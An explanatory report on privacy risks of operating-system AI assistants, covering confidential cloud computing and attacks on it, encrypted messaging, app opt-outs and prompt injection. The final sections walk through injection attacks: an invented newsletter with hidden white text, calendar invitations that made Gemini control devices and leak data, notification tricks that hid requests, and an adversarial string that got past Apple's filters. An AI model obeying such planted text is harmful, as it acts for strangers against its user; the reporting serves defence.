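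Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for a phone. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* lists its five requirements:

- Stateless computation: the server uses the data only to answer the request and keeps none of it.
- Enforceable guarantees: the protection comes from the technology, so it doesn't depend on employees following a policy.
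- No privileged runtime access: Apple's staff have no special way into a running server, even to fix a fault.
- Non-targetability: an attacker can't single out one person's requests without attacking the system as a whole.
- Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can check that the servers run the software that Apple has published.

Until June 2026, all of this ran on Apple's own chips in Apple's data centres. It now also runs in Google's data centres. Fierce Network's *Apple tries to prove trust is portable* lists the hardware there as NVIDIA graphics processors, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple says it has "complete control" over the software.

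The arrangement relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that isolates a computation so that the server's operator should be unable to read it. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, on Schneier on Security, explains that a TEE separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. For the most demanding Siri AI requests, Google runs the machines, Apple controls the software, and Intel and NVIDIA make the processors, whose security features have to work. Users therefore have to trust the engineering of several companies instead of Google's good intentions.

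A phone can't inspect a distant server, so it relies on remote attestation, a signed statement about what the server is running. In outline, it works like this:

1. While the server starts up, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. Changing a single character of the software would change the fingerprint.
2. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a secret key that is built into the chip.
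3. The phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of the releases that Apple has published.
4. If they match, the phone encrypts the request so that only the checked server can read it.

A valid attestation is good evidence that a genuine chip has loaded a particular piece of software. It doesn't show that the software is free of errors, or that nobody has extracted the chip's secret key. It also doesn't limit what the phone sends. If the phone sends a month of family messages to answer a question about one date, the server can pass every check and still process far more data than it needed.

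Outsiders can check more of Apple's system than is usual for a cloud service. Apple publishes the software for inspection and gives researchers access to live servers in a research mode, according to Neowin's *Apple is expanding Private Cloud Compute beyond its own data centers*. But when Apple announced the move to Google's data centres, it said the protections there would reach full strength only gradually over the summer test period. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit, but it covers the controls over the system that provisions the servers, so it provides little evidence about how the AI service treats a request.

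Users can check the Apple Intelligence Report to see what their device has already sent. Chung and Badhe point out that such a record isn't the same as a warning before the data leaves the device.

#### Google's version and its new memory

Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, dates from November 2025 and also processes data in isolated hardware. Chung and Badhe note that Google has published its architecture and that the security firm NCC Group has reviewed parts of it. Human reviewers may see some ordinary Gemini conversations, so Private AI Compute can't cover everything people do with Gemini. Users therefore need to know which of Google's two cloud systems handles a feature, but the assistant's answers look much the same on screen either way.

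In September 2026 Google announced that Private AI Compute would get a lasting memory. *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (Google DeepMind, 2026) presents this as a way to give memory stored in the cloud the privacy of a device. According to *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory* (Pogorelec, 2026), the benefit is that an assistant could remember on a laptop what the user told it on a phone.

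The memory would make the assistant more useful, but it would also give attackers more to steal. If a server forgets each request, an attacker who breaks in can see only the requests that come afterward. If it stores a memory, the attacker has a reason to go after past data too, so the memory's safety depends heavily on who holds the keys. Apple faces a smaller version of this problem. In longer conversations, Private Cloud Compute keeps an encrypted cache between questions, which it can't read until the user's device supplies the keys again.

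### How researchers have broken such systems

In July 2026 the security company Sentry described a flaw in Private Cloud Compute itself. Sentry's founder, Drinor Selmanaj, had received a $150,000 bounty for it. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Sentry, 2026) identifies the flaw as a path traversal, in which software accepts a file path that leads outside the folder it is supposed to use. According to Belfiore's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (2026), a faulty check during start-up let Selmanaj use the highest system rights to write files to a server, and then divert data linked to the server's AI requests to another machine.

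Attestation doesn't protect against a flaw like this, because the flawed software is the approved version and so has the right fingerprint. The bounty does show that Apple's openness to researchers works to some extent, since Apple heard about the flaw from someone who wanted it fixed.

The fingerprint can also leave something out. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports on a TEE system that Meta built to summarise WhatsApp messages. Before the launch, the auditors found several vulnerabilities that compromised the system's privacy, all of which Meta has fixed. The auditors concluded that any input missing from the fingerprint can give attackers a way to compromise the system. For example, if a server reads a settings file that the hardware didn't include in the fingerprint, whoever controls that file may be able to change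 what the server does without changing the attestation.

Smaller companies have made cruder mistakes. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a breach at Phala, a company that sells AI processing in TEEs. The server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At another provider, NEAR AI, an attacker ran malicious code inside the protected machine in November because nobody had set a password for an administrative function. Outside reviewers had noticed the missing password in August but not the rest of the attack. Miller and several other volunteers also reviewed a third service, Venice, and missed a flaw in its encryption. Publishing code lets outsiders look for mistakes, but they may still miss them.

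Another weakness is that attestation identifies the software but not the machine's location. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden studied a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker could let the user's device verify a legitimate server and then redirect its data to a malicious one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying attestation to the connection, and none stopped the attack. SC Media names Meta's system for WhatsApp among the affected products, but not Apple's or Google's systems.

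#### Attacks with a screwdriver

The most troublesome attacks for Apple's arrangement with Google require physical access to the server. In 2025, researchers published WireTap and Battering RAM, which work against trusted execution environments (TEEs) from Intel and AMD. Both place a device between the processor and its memory. A third attack, TEE.fail, followed in October 2025 and extracted signing keys from newer Intel processors, including ones that support TDX, the Intel technology Apple relies on in Google's data centres. With such a key, an attacker can sign a false attestation for an unprotected machine.

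*TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a post from the blockchain research group Flashbots, stresses that TEE makers never promised protection against someone with physical access to the hardware. That is a fair defence of the chip makers, but it is little help to a user who wants protection from the company running the servers. The ACLU, the American civil liberties organisation, made this objection to Meta's system, where the operator has physical access to every server.

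Apple's position is somewhat better, since the company that runs the machines doesn't control the software. Non-targetability, which means an attacker can't easily single out one user, also helps. A dishonest technician who opened up one server would get requests from whoever happened to be connected to it, and would need to tamper with many servers to have a good chance of catching a particular person's requests.

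Withdrawing trust from broken hardware can also take a long time. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, vulnerable machines still passed attestation as trusted months after researchers disclosed two attacks in 2022.

Of all these attacks, only Selmanaj's targeted Apple's servers directly. The operator of an ordinary cloud service can read users' data without any attack, so Private Cloud Compute is a large improvement, though it offers a weaker guarantee than keeping the data on the phone.

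### Encrypted chats and the assistant at the end

In the example of the operation, encryption protected the mother's message on its way to the phone. The assistant read the message after it arrived, when the phone had to decrypt it to show it to the user.

EFF published Portnoy and Klosowski's *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (2026) on 18 September 2026, four days after Apple began releasing Siri AI. The article starts from the assumption behind secure messaging that what each end of a conversation holds is private to the participants. Encryption can give a mathematical guarantee that the messaging company can't read the messages, but it has never been able to guarantee what happens once a message is on someone's phone. Portnoy and Klosowski are less concerned about AI features that run entirely on the device. They mainly doubt features that send the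 text to a server, even one with a trusted execution environment (TEE).

The recipient of an encrypted message could always take a screenshot of it or paste it into a chatbot. According to Tech Policy Press' *Can bots read your encrypted messages*, that wouldn't strictly violate end-to-end encryption, though it might well violate the sender's trust. But the article argues that if software shares the message on the user's behalf, it has to preserve the protection that the encryption gave. The dispute is then about what counts as an "end", and whether a sealed server can be part of one.

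Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, make the best case for sealed servers. Their example is Incognito Chat, which Meta announced in May 2026 for conversations with its AI on WhatsApp. With most chatbots, the company can read every conversation, and users have only its promise not to misuse them. Christakis and Swire argue that Incognito Chat's protection is "architectural rather than contractual", because Meta has built the system so that it can't read the conversation. They regard this as the closest equivalent to the way WhatsApp protects messages between two people. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* also defends the design, but notes that outsiders can so far verify only part of it.

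*AI Assistants*, an article based on academic work about encryption and AI, by contrast rates TEEs as better than processing readable text on an ordinary server but not as a replacement for end-to-end encryption. It mentions fully homomorphic encryption as a method with confidentiality as strong as that of end-to-end encryption. This method lets a server calculate with data it can't read. For example, given two encrypted numbers, the server can produce their encrypted sum. But the method is still far too slow and expensive for anything as demanding as a modern AI model.

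The two sides are partly talking about different situations. Someone who opens Incognito Chat has decided to tell an AI something, and a TEE reduces the number of people who might find out. The mother was writing to her child, so if the assistant sends her message to a sealed server, the TEE limits the damage, but the message has still gone somewhere she had no reason to expect. Reuter (2026), in the German-language *Wie KI-Assistenten verschlüsselte Messenger unsicher machen*, considers the problem fundamental because nobody can guarantee that a chat is private once assistants read along.

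EFF wants system-level AI to stay out of encrypted conversations unless the user opts in. As of November 2026, iPhone users can exclude a messaging app from the assistant's access, and Signal has begun to block assistants. Neither measure gives the mother a say over what her child's phone does with a message from an app the assistant can still read.

### Is it enough to keep everything on the device?

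Running the model on the phone is one response to worries about servers, but Chung and Badhe argue that it settles only where the computation happens, not which data the assistant may combine, how long it keeps the results or what it does with them. For example, a model on a laptop could read a personal email about medical leave and mention the leave in a draft to the user's colleagues. The user would have good reason to be upset, even though no data had gone to an AI company.

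Under the theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits the setting it came from. A patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist but not to an employer. Similarly, permission to read the calendar doesn't settle whether an assistant may combine an event with an email, store a conclusion and use it in a message a month later.

Chung and Badhe turned this into a scoring method. They rate a feature on five dimensions, from 0 (a control is demonstrably absent) to 3 (the control is enforced and tested). A company's bare assertion earns at most a 1. A specific, documented design can earn a 2. A 3 requires test results, including results from attempts to make the control fail and from tests repeated after updates. If the evidence is missing, the score is "undetermined" rather than 0.

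They applied the method to four features, using mainly the companies' public documentation:

| Feature | Limits on data access | Keeping contexts apart | Memory and deletion | Control of actions and cloud use | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model for developers (2025 version) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute, single request | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |
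| Android's on-device Gemini Nano | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Windows Recall | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |

Private Cloud Compute and Recall get identical scores, but Chung and Badhe warn against reading the table as a ranking. Both systems get a 2 for memory, for example, even though Private Cloud Compute is designed to delete every request and Recall exists to store data. Apple earned the score by specifying that its servers don't retain requests, and Microsoft by documenting what Recall stores and for how long.

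The first two columns show that all four features have broad boundaries, such as keeping one app's requests separate from another's. None has documented limits that depend on the task. Such limits would stop an assistant from reading a month of messages to find one date.

The study has limits. Chung and Badhe tested no devices, so a company's actual controls may be better or worse than those it has documented. To check the method, one of them and a colleague separately scored a similar set of 20 items and agreed on 19, but 12 of the 20 were in dimensions where every feature got the same score. Both authors work for Google, as did the colleague. They left out Google's Private AI Compute and the complete assistants, including Gemini. Google's large cloud business could also benefit from the argument that local processing isn't enough, although Google's phones would have to meet the same higher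 standard.

In one proposed test of a real assistant, the tester hides a made-up code word, "orchid-17", next to a private fact in personal emails that the assistant has no reason to read, then asks it to prepare for a work meeting. If either the code word or the fact influences the answer, the assistant has failed. If neither does, the assistant may still have read the emails, so the tester would also need a log of what it retrieved. To test deletion, the tester plants a note, deletes it and searches the index, summaries and caches for remains. Independent results from such tests of Siri AI and Gemini would be more useful than another set of scores based on documents.

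#### The case for local processing

Chung and Badhe accept that local processing reduces exposure to outsiders, which is most of what its defenders need to claim. If the data never reaches a server, the company's employees can't read it there, hackers can't steal it there, and a court can't order the company to hand it over. The user also doesn't need to trust an attestation, and most of the attacks on TEEs described above don't apply.

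Data kept on devices is also harder to steal at scale. A thief would have to break into a thousand devices to copy a thousand local indexes, whereas a flaw in a server may expose everyone whose requests pass through it. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a personal post by the ACLU article's author, treats local processing as the minimum for people who really want AI in their chats. Portnoy and Klosowski also judge on-device features less harshly.

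These arguments are convincing within their limits and compatible with Chung and Badhe's. Given the same data and task, running the model locally is better for privacy. But a local assistant that indexes everything can be riskier than a cloud assistant that receives one message, especially if the likely intruder is close by. Chung and Badhe mention people who share a device, survivors of abuse, employees whose company manages their computer, and journalists who may be forced to unlock theirs. For a person whose partner knows the PIN, a searchable history on the phone may be more dangerous than a copy in a data centre the partner can't access.

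## Can apps and other people keep the assistant out?

The mother who wrote about her operation can't turn off the assistant on her child's phone or exclude the messaging app from it. The company that makes the chat app promised them both secrecy, but it doesn't control the phone either. Employers also have data on devices that other people use, though they have much better tools for keeping the assistant out.

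### Why correspondents have no setting

In *Android's Agentic Future*, Google promises "explicit user control" over Gemini. Users can switch features off, Gemini works only in the apps they allow, and Google planned a log of the apps an assistant had used in the past 24 hours. These controls are all on the user's device, so people who write to that user can't change the settings or read the log, and they usually don't know whether the phone has an assistant.

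A setting that let senders keep a recipient's assistant from reading their messages would be hard to build. The sender's preference would have to be attached to each message, and every app, search index and assistant that later handled the text would have to apply it. Chat apps already do something similar with disappearing messages, which works because the same company wrote the software at both ends. But a system-level assistant is outside the chat app, so the app often can't make it skip one person's messages and can only try to hide them from the operating system.

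Privacy law gives the mother little practical help. The GDPR doesn't apply to people who handle data for purely personal purposes, so she has no claim against her child. It can apply to the company that supplies the assistant, but she would first have to find out that the assistant had read her message.

Meanwhile, assistants are gaining access to more of what other people write. In September 2026, the Chinese company ByteDance released a consumer version of its phone assistant, Doubao, that searches the photos, messages and notes on a phone, according to TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026).

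### Signal's case against system-wide agents

Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, argues that AI agents in the operating system endanger every app that promises privacy. To arrange a dinner with friends, for example, an agent needs the user's contacts and decrypted messages, including those in Signal. The messages then enter the model's context window, the text it is currently working from. Whittaker said in January 2026 that an attacker who can hijack the context window no longer needs to break the encryption, according to Slashdot's *AI Agents 'Perilous' for Secure Apps Such as Signal, Whittaker Says* (2026).

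Signal can't fix this weakness by changing its own code because the agent is part of the operating system. In an interview for Nolan's *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging* (2025), Whittaker said such access "nullifies our reason for being". The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’* describes an essay in *The Economist* in which Whittaker accused operating system companies of "hollowing out" Signal's ability to guarantee privacy.

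The best reply is that recipients are entitled to use tools on messages people send them. They may have a screen reader speak a message or ask a friend what it means, and asking an assistant to translate it isn't very different. If senders could veto assistants, they would decide which tools a blind or forgetful person may use on their own phone. Signal has also always had to trust the operating system, which draws its messages on the screen. Meta makes a narrower version of this reply for its own messaging apps. It told Nolan that its AI features work only when users choose them, and that the assistant can't read messages unless someone sends them to it.

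This is convincing for a single message that the user deliberately hands over. It is weaker for an agent that reads a whole chat history in case something is useful, because nobody has chosen to share any particular message. Unlike a screen reader, an agent may also follow instructions it finds in the text.

Whittaker also overstates the case. Encryption still protects messages in transit, even if both phones have an assistant. But Whittaker's proposals are fairly modest. Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks*, a record of a panel discussion, lists them as opt-outs for developers, open implementations and stricter security engineering. With a developer opt-out, Signal could keep agents out, and people who want an assistant in their chats could use another app.

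### How Signal blocked Recall

Microsoft gave ordinary apps no opt-out designed for Recall's screenshots, so Signal used a Windows feature meant for films. The feature lets a streaming service mark its window as protected, which makes the window appear blank in screenshots. In *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*, published on Signal's blog on 21 May 2025, jlund (2025) announced that Signal's Windows 11 app would use this protection by default. In the post, jlund complains that apps have "essentially no control" over what Recall captures, although Microsoft already excluded private browser windows.

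The mark blocks all screen capture, including capture that users need. jlund warned that some screen readers and magnifiers for people with visual impairments might stop working correctly, so Signal lets users turn the protection off after showing them a warning. Signal's *Screen Security* help page recommends that they first turn off Recall or add Signal to Recall's list of filtered apps. A person with poor eyesight may therefore have to change settings in two programs to get the privacy that other users have automatically.

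Signal's setting covers only the user's own computer, so it can't stop a friend from capturing the chat on theirs. But Signal turned it on for everyone with Windows 11, so it also protects people whose friends have never heard of Recall. People can't control the settings on a friend's computer, and an app maker's refusal to allow capture is probably the closest substitute available to them.

### What developers can refuse now

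Microsoft recommends that developers who want to keep their Windows apps out of Recall block screen capture, as Signal did. It gives browser makers separate guidance for private windows. Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* explains that users can also filter out individual apps, but developers don't control that choice.

Android developers can choose not to offer structured app actions, and an app can turn its own actions off again, according to *Android intelligent OS core modules* (utzcoz, 2026), an analysis of Android's source code. Developers have much less control over Android's screen automation, called Computer Control. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* tells developers that they are "fully in control" of structured actions but that the preinstalled assistant is in control of screen automation. Google's *Android Computer Control*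 says that Computer Control works without changes to the app once the user has agreed, and it lists no way for the developer to refuse.

Google limits which apps Gemini can operate. *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026) found that Google's servers send phones a list of permitted apps. On 12 November 2026, the list for the stable version of Android 17 had 114 apps, eight more than two days earlier, and a test version had another 20. In India, the list included the food delivery app Zomato but not its rival Swiggy.

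For now, Gemini's screen automation can't operate an app that isn't on the list. But Google can add the app from its servers at any time, so a developer who wants to keep it out depends on Google's decision.

Android apps can block screenshots of sensitive screens, though many don't. Pen Test Partners' *Android AI UX is great until it leaks your data* warns that AI features such as Circle to Search can send a picture of an unprotected screen to Google for processing. Google's *Enhancing Android security* describes a more precise tool in Android 16. With one line of code, a developer can hide part of a screen from apps that misuse accessibility services, while genuine accessibility tools can still read it. Google built this to stop malicious apps, not its own assistant, but it suggests that an operating system can keep unwanted software from reading the screen without the harm to accessibility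 that Signal had to accept on Windows.

On Apple's devices, developers can keep their app out of the Spotlight index, but it is up to the user to stop Siri AI from reading the open app by using the Excluded Apps setting.

### The Doubao phone

Companies with large apps can also keep the assistant out by making their apps stop working properly on the phone. Several Chinese companies did this in December 2025, when ByteDance's assistant appeared on ZTE's Nubia M153 phone. The phone was a technology preview, limited to 30,000 units at 3,499 yuan each, according to DoNews' *第二代豆包手机开售，智能体手机到了交卷时间* (2026).

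Doubao worked by screen automation, using an Android permission called INJECT_EVENTS that lets software send taps and keystrokes to any app as if a person had made them. Phone makers normally reserve this permission for their own system components. One expert quoted in Yicai Global's *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* said that ZTE's phone treated Doubao as if it were part of the operating system. Doubao's team acknowledged that the permission was system-level but denied any malicious hacking.

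Trouble began the day after the phone went on sale. DoNews describes what users experienced:

- WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, warned of an abnormal login environment, logged some users out and briefly froze some accounts.
- Taobao, Xianyu and Damai, which belong to Alibaba, repeatedly asked users to prove they were human, crashed or logged them out.
- The apps of the Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank stopped logins and payments because of a "risk environment".

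The payment service Alipay was one of the first to impose restrictions, according to Tech Edition (2025). ByteDance gave way within days, stopping the assistant from operating banking and payment apps and from collecting rewards that apps offer to encourage visits. Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) notes that ByteDance also restricted the assistant in games. At the same time, the company called for protecting users' lawful right to use AI, China Daily (2025) reported.

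The phone had sold out quickly, and resellers at times asked more than 10,000 yuan for it. After the blocks, the resale price fell to between 2,000 and 3,000 yuan, according to Huxiu's *豆包二代手机幕后* (2026). That is less than the phone cost new. The blocks probably explain much of the fall.

#### The second phone asks first

ZTE began selling a successor, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, in September 2026, starting at 5,999 yuan (TechNode, *Nubia NaviX Ultra, the second-generation Doubao Phone, launches from RMB 5,999*, 2026). Its assistant can still operate apps through simulated taps, but ByteDance offers this only as a beta, according to Ma's *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (2026).

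The main change is a protocol through which an app declares whether it allows screen automation, so the user and the app maker now both have to agree. ByteDance opened a 30-day notice period, during which the assistant was in principle limited to system apps, ByteDance's own apps and outside apps that had explicitly accepted. Payments and other sensitive steps require the user's fingerprint.

Few outside apps had agreed to let the agent operate them by 18 September. DoNews names the ride-hailing service Caocao as one that had, while WeChat, Taobao and Alipay were still unavailable to the agent. Hsiao (2026), in *ByteDance's second AI-agent phone drops forced automation for permission*, similarly concluded that apps were "mostly not yet" willing to let an agent operate the phone.

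#### Security or business?

The app makers had good security reasons to react. A bank looks for signs that software is operating a customer's account, because thieves use such software too. Sun (2025) concludes that Doubao crossed lines that many app developers draw for security. Tencent denied taking any targeted action, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance riles smartphone ecosystem with AI pitch* (2025). The denial is plausible for the first few days, since an existing fraud filter could have reacted to the simulated taps without anyone at Tencent deciding to block a competitor.

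The app owners also had money at stake. If an assistant does the shopping, the user no longer sees the ads in the shopping app, and the app's owner learns less about the user. Lawfare describes the dispute as partly a contest over the traffic and data that Tencent had kept inside WeChat. Sun asks whether things would have gone differently if Tencent had launched the phone.

The mix of motives probably varied between apps. Banks earn little from people browsing their apps, so their motive was more likely security. The ban on collecting rewards protected a marketing budget, since an app gains nothing by paying software to visit it. For WeChat and Taobao, both motives are strong.

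Later events make security less convincing as the only explanation. ByteDance added the fingerprint check and agreed to ask permission, yet the largest apps still stayed out. Alipay is also among the first partners of another agent phone, the STEPX Neo from the AI company StepFun, according to DoNews. So Alipay does not object to AI agents in general, though its arrangement with StepFun may use structured actions, which are easier to secure than simulated taps.

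App companies still have some reason for caution. ZTE and ByteDance say the second phone completed just over 80% of tasks from start to finish, in scenarios they chose themselves. If almost one task in five fails, a payment company might reasonably wait before letting the assistant in.

A veto for app makers therefore protects both privacy and market power. Signal could use it to keep encrypted messages away from an assistant, and Taobao could use it to keep people seeing its advertisements. One way to separate the two would be to let any app block an assistant from reading private content, but require a dominant app to give specific reasons for refusing an action that its customer has requested.

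### Employers and public bodies can switch it off

In February 2026 the European Parliament disabled built-in AI features, including virtual assistants and writing tools, on the work devices of its members and staff, according to the OECD's *European Parliament Disables AI Functions on Lawmakers' Devices Over Security Concerns* (2026). The OECD classes the decision as precautionary and records no actual harm.

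The Parliament's technical support desk said in an internal email that some features sent data to the cloud for tasks the device could have handled itself. It was still assessing how much data the companies received and considered it "safer to keep such features disabled" until that was clear. *EU Parliament blocks AI tools over cyber, privacy fears* quotes the email and reports that the Parliament wouldn't say which features or systems it meant.

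The Parliament treated missing information as a reason to switch the features off, whereas on consumer phones they usually stay on until the owner turns them off. The Parliament's approach seems sensible for an institution that holds other people's confidential letters. But Digital Watch's *AI features disabled on MEP tablets amid European Parliament security concerns* reports that the measure did not cover most third-party apps, and that the Parliament only advised members to review the AI settings on their personal devices. The assistant may therefore be unable to read a letter to a member on the official tablet but able to read it on the member's own phone.

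Administrators can block the assistant because organisations manage their devices centrally. Under a security rule for Android 16, published by STIG Viewer (2026), the administrator of phones that an organisation owns turns on a restriction called "Disallow assist content" and keeps Gemini off the list of apps that employees may install. The administrator then tries to start the assistant on a phone to check that it doesn't open. The restriction also stops a copy of Gemini that was already installed. For structured actions, utzcoz found that Android checks the employer's policy before each call and refuses any call the policy forbids.

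On Windows, administrators can stop Recall from saving any pictures of the screen. They can instead exclude particular apps, but only on the Enterprise and Education editions, according to the policy text *Set a list of apps to be filtered from snapshots for Recall*. Apple also lets administrators turn off individual features.

These controls need regular review because new operating system versions add ways for an assistant to get data. Google's *What's new for enterprise in Android 17* says that authorised assistants can now use structured actions to read data about the device itself. An administrator who wrote a policy for Android 16 would have to check whether it covers this access.

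An organisation that refuses the assistant can also lose something it wants to keep. According to *Google will let schools turn off AI* (Bhatia, 2026), Google plans to disable Gemini and its other AI tools for school pupils in 2027, but schools that block AI will lose Google Search too. They can switch to another search engine, but they would give up a service that many of them used long before it included generative AI.

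## Can a message or web page take control of the assistant?

When an assistant can read the contents of an app, it can also read what strangers have written there. Anyone who knows a user's email address can send them a message, and a calendar can show invitations from people the user has never met. Researchers have several times used prompt injection, in which the assistant follows instructions in such text, against assistants that were already on people's phones.

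### One stream of text

A language model takes in a single stream of text. When a user asks about their email, the assistant's software combines the company's standing instructions, the user's question and the emails into one input. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* explains that text from an email or web page can therefore work as a command even if the user didn't intend it as one.

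Ordinary software keeps commands and data apart. If someone saves a contact under the name "Delete all photos", the address book simply displays those words, because no part of the program treats a name as a command. A language model has no such fixed division. Developers can mark where outside text begins and ends, and train the model to ignore any orders within it. This makes the model less likely to follow those orders, but no rule in the software enforces this, and an attacker can search for wording that gets around the training.

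Emails also contain legitimate requests. "Please bring your insurance card" belongs in a summary, and many users would like the assistant to turn it into a reminder. So the model can't ignore every request in an email. It has to work out which ones the user would want it to act on, from text that somebody else wrote.

### An invented example

Suppose a bakery emails its customers a newsletter. At the bottom, in white letters on a white background, the bakery asks any AI assistant that reads the email to set a daily reminder to buy rye bread.

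1. The newsletter arrives in a customer's inbox. Nothing happens yet.
2. That evening the customer asks the assistant, "Do I need to do anything about today's emails?"
3. The assistant fetches the day's twelve emails. It gets the text without the colours, so the white sentence looks like any other.
4. The assistant's software passes the question and the emails to the model together.
5. The model should treat the sentence as part of an advertisement. This time it treats it as part of the job, which was, after all, to find things to do.
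6. The model calls the reminder app's "create a reminder" action. The operating system carries it out, because the assistant has permission to set reminders.
7. The customer reads a summary of the emails. From the next morning, their phone reminds them to buy rye bread.

The bakery had no access to the phone, and the customer never opened the newsletter. If the customer had pasted it into a chatbot app with no connection to the rest of the phone, the worst result would have been a summary that recommended rye bread. An attacker could use the same steps to steal the customer's bank statements, but would need a different sentence and an assistant that can send email.

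### The confused deputy

The sixth step is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks permission to do something tricks a program that has it into doing it for them. The programmer Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler could write to a protected folder that held its statistics and the computer's billing file. Users couldn't write there, but they could tell the compiler where to save some of its output. One user gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it.

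The operating system had checked that the compiler could write to that folder, but not on whose behalf it was writing. A phone has the same problem with an assistant. It can confirm that the assistant has permission to set reminders, but that doesn't show whether the request came from the user or the bakery.

Hardy's compiler accepted file names in one place, so a programmer could find and close the gap. But an assistant accepts requests in ordinary language, so an attacker can phrase the same request in countless ways.

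### Why the operating system layer raises the stakes

An assistant has what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" if it can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can send information out. A stranger can trick such an assistant into handing over the data. In 2025, researchers did this to Microsoft 365 Copilot with a single email, in an attack called EchoLeak. Scientific American notes that a phone assistant with the new Siri's abilities combines all three abilities in the trifecta. Microsoft warns about this kind of attack, known as prompt injection, in its Windows agents.

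A chatbot app may also have all three if the user connects it to an email account and lets it browse the web, but a system-level assistant usually has more of each. It reads text from many more strangers, because anyone with the user's phone number can put words into a notification, and any website or app can put them on the screen. *MobileInject* (2026), a study of attacks on phone agents, points out that an attacker can spread malicious material across different apps, pages and moments, so that it takes effect only when the agent switches between apps.

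*(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026) examined open-source phone agents and found ways of attacking them that are harmless or don't exist for conventional apps. Some attacks target what the agent sees on the screen. Others use debugging tools and system-wide messages whose sender Android doesn't verify.

### Calendar invitations against Gemini

The most detailed published attack on a shipped assistant is from early 2025. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested Gemini on the web, in its mobile app and in Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. In most tests, they sent the victim a calendar invitation with an instruction in its title, which Gemini read when the victim asked about upcoming events.

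Google had anticipated part of the problem. Gemini had separate components for the calendar, email, the smart home and so on, and only a central model could start them, so an instruction that reached the calendar component couldn't turn on the boiler directly. But the calendar component passed its results to the central model, including the event title that contained the instruction. The instruction was to wait until the user next typed something like "thanks" and then act. Gemini turned on the boiler when the victim thanked it for reading out the events.

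Using the same approach, the researchers opened the windows in an apartment, deleted a calendar event, and started a Zoom call that streamed video of the victim. They also sent the titles of six meetings to a server that recorded them. In another attack, they used an email instead of an invitation and stole the subject line of a different email.

The attacks that opened other apps, such as Zoom or the browser, worked only on Android, because they depended on permissions that Android gave Gemini. The same assistant could do less harm where the operating system gave it fewer permissions, which is unusually direct evidence of how building in an assistant affects safety.

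The paper lists 14 threats but doesn't demonstrate all of them itself. It relies on someone else's earlier work for disinformation planted in Gemini's long-term memory, and it infers from the email theft that a self-spreading worm would be possible. Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats as high risk or worse, but this headline figure isn't a success rate, and the paper doesn't give one. The experiments show that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would have worked on other people's accounts.

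An attacker needed only the victim's email address and a laptop, with no special knowledge of AI. Google Calendar users can choose to see invitations only from known senders, or only after responding, but the researchers expect most people not to change the setting. The setting also wouldn't stop attacks from a boss, a former partner or anyone else who is already a known sender.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Before they published in August, Google added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and software that checks for injected instructions. In a statement in the paper, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video.

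#### Attacks through notifications

The security company SafeBreach, where Yair works, reported another attack on Gemini the same August. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞，黑客利用特殊构造通知信息为AI“下毒”* (2026), the attack arrived in notifications from text messages or WhatsApp. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications*, adds Slack, the workplace chat app. The attack made Gemini treat a sensitive action as already approved by the user.

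SafeBreach showed two ways to do this. One asked a question in a language the victim understood but put the real request in a language they didn't read. The other hid the real request in a link, which Gemini didn't read aloud, so someone using it by voice heard only a harmless question. In both cases, the user's "yes" approved the hidden request. An attacker could use the method to control smart-home devices or to change a phone number in the victim's contacts, so that later messages from the attacker would seem to come from a friend.

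Google mitigated the attack in mid-November 2025 by improving its detection software. SafeBreach had tested a released assistant, but the reports give no success rate. The attack still matters because confirmations were one of Google's defenses against the calendar invitations. A confirmation protects users only if they can see or hear exactly what they are approving, and people often listen to their phones with the screen off.

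### Apple's model, and the missing test of Siri AI

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an independent test of Siri AI's resistance to prompt injection. When Apple presented Siri AI in June, Scientific American noted that no independent researchers had tested it in real-world use. The closest result is for the earlier on-device model that Apple makes available to other companies' apps.

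RSAC, the organisation behind the RSA security conference, attacked that model in 2025. Its paper, *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, reports success with 76 of 100 random prompts. The researchers used a computer search to find a string of apparent gibberish that made the model drop its task and follow a new instruction. They also disguised the forbidden text so that Apple's filters, which check the model's input and output, didn't recognise it.

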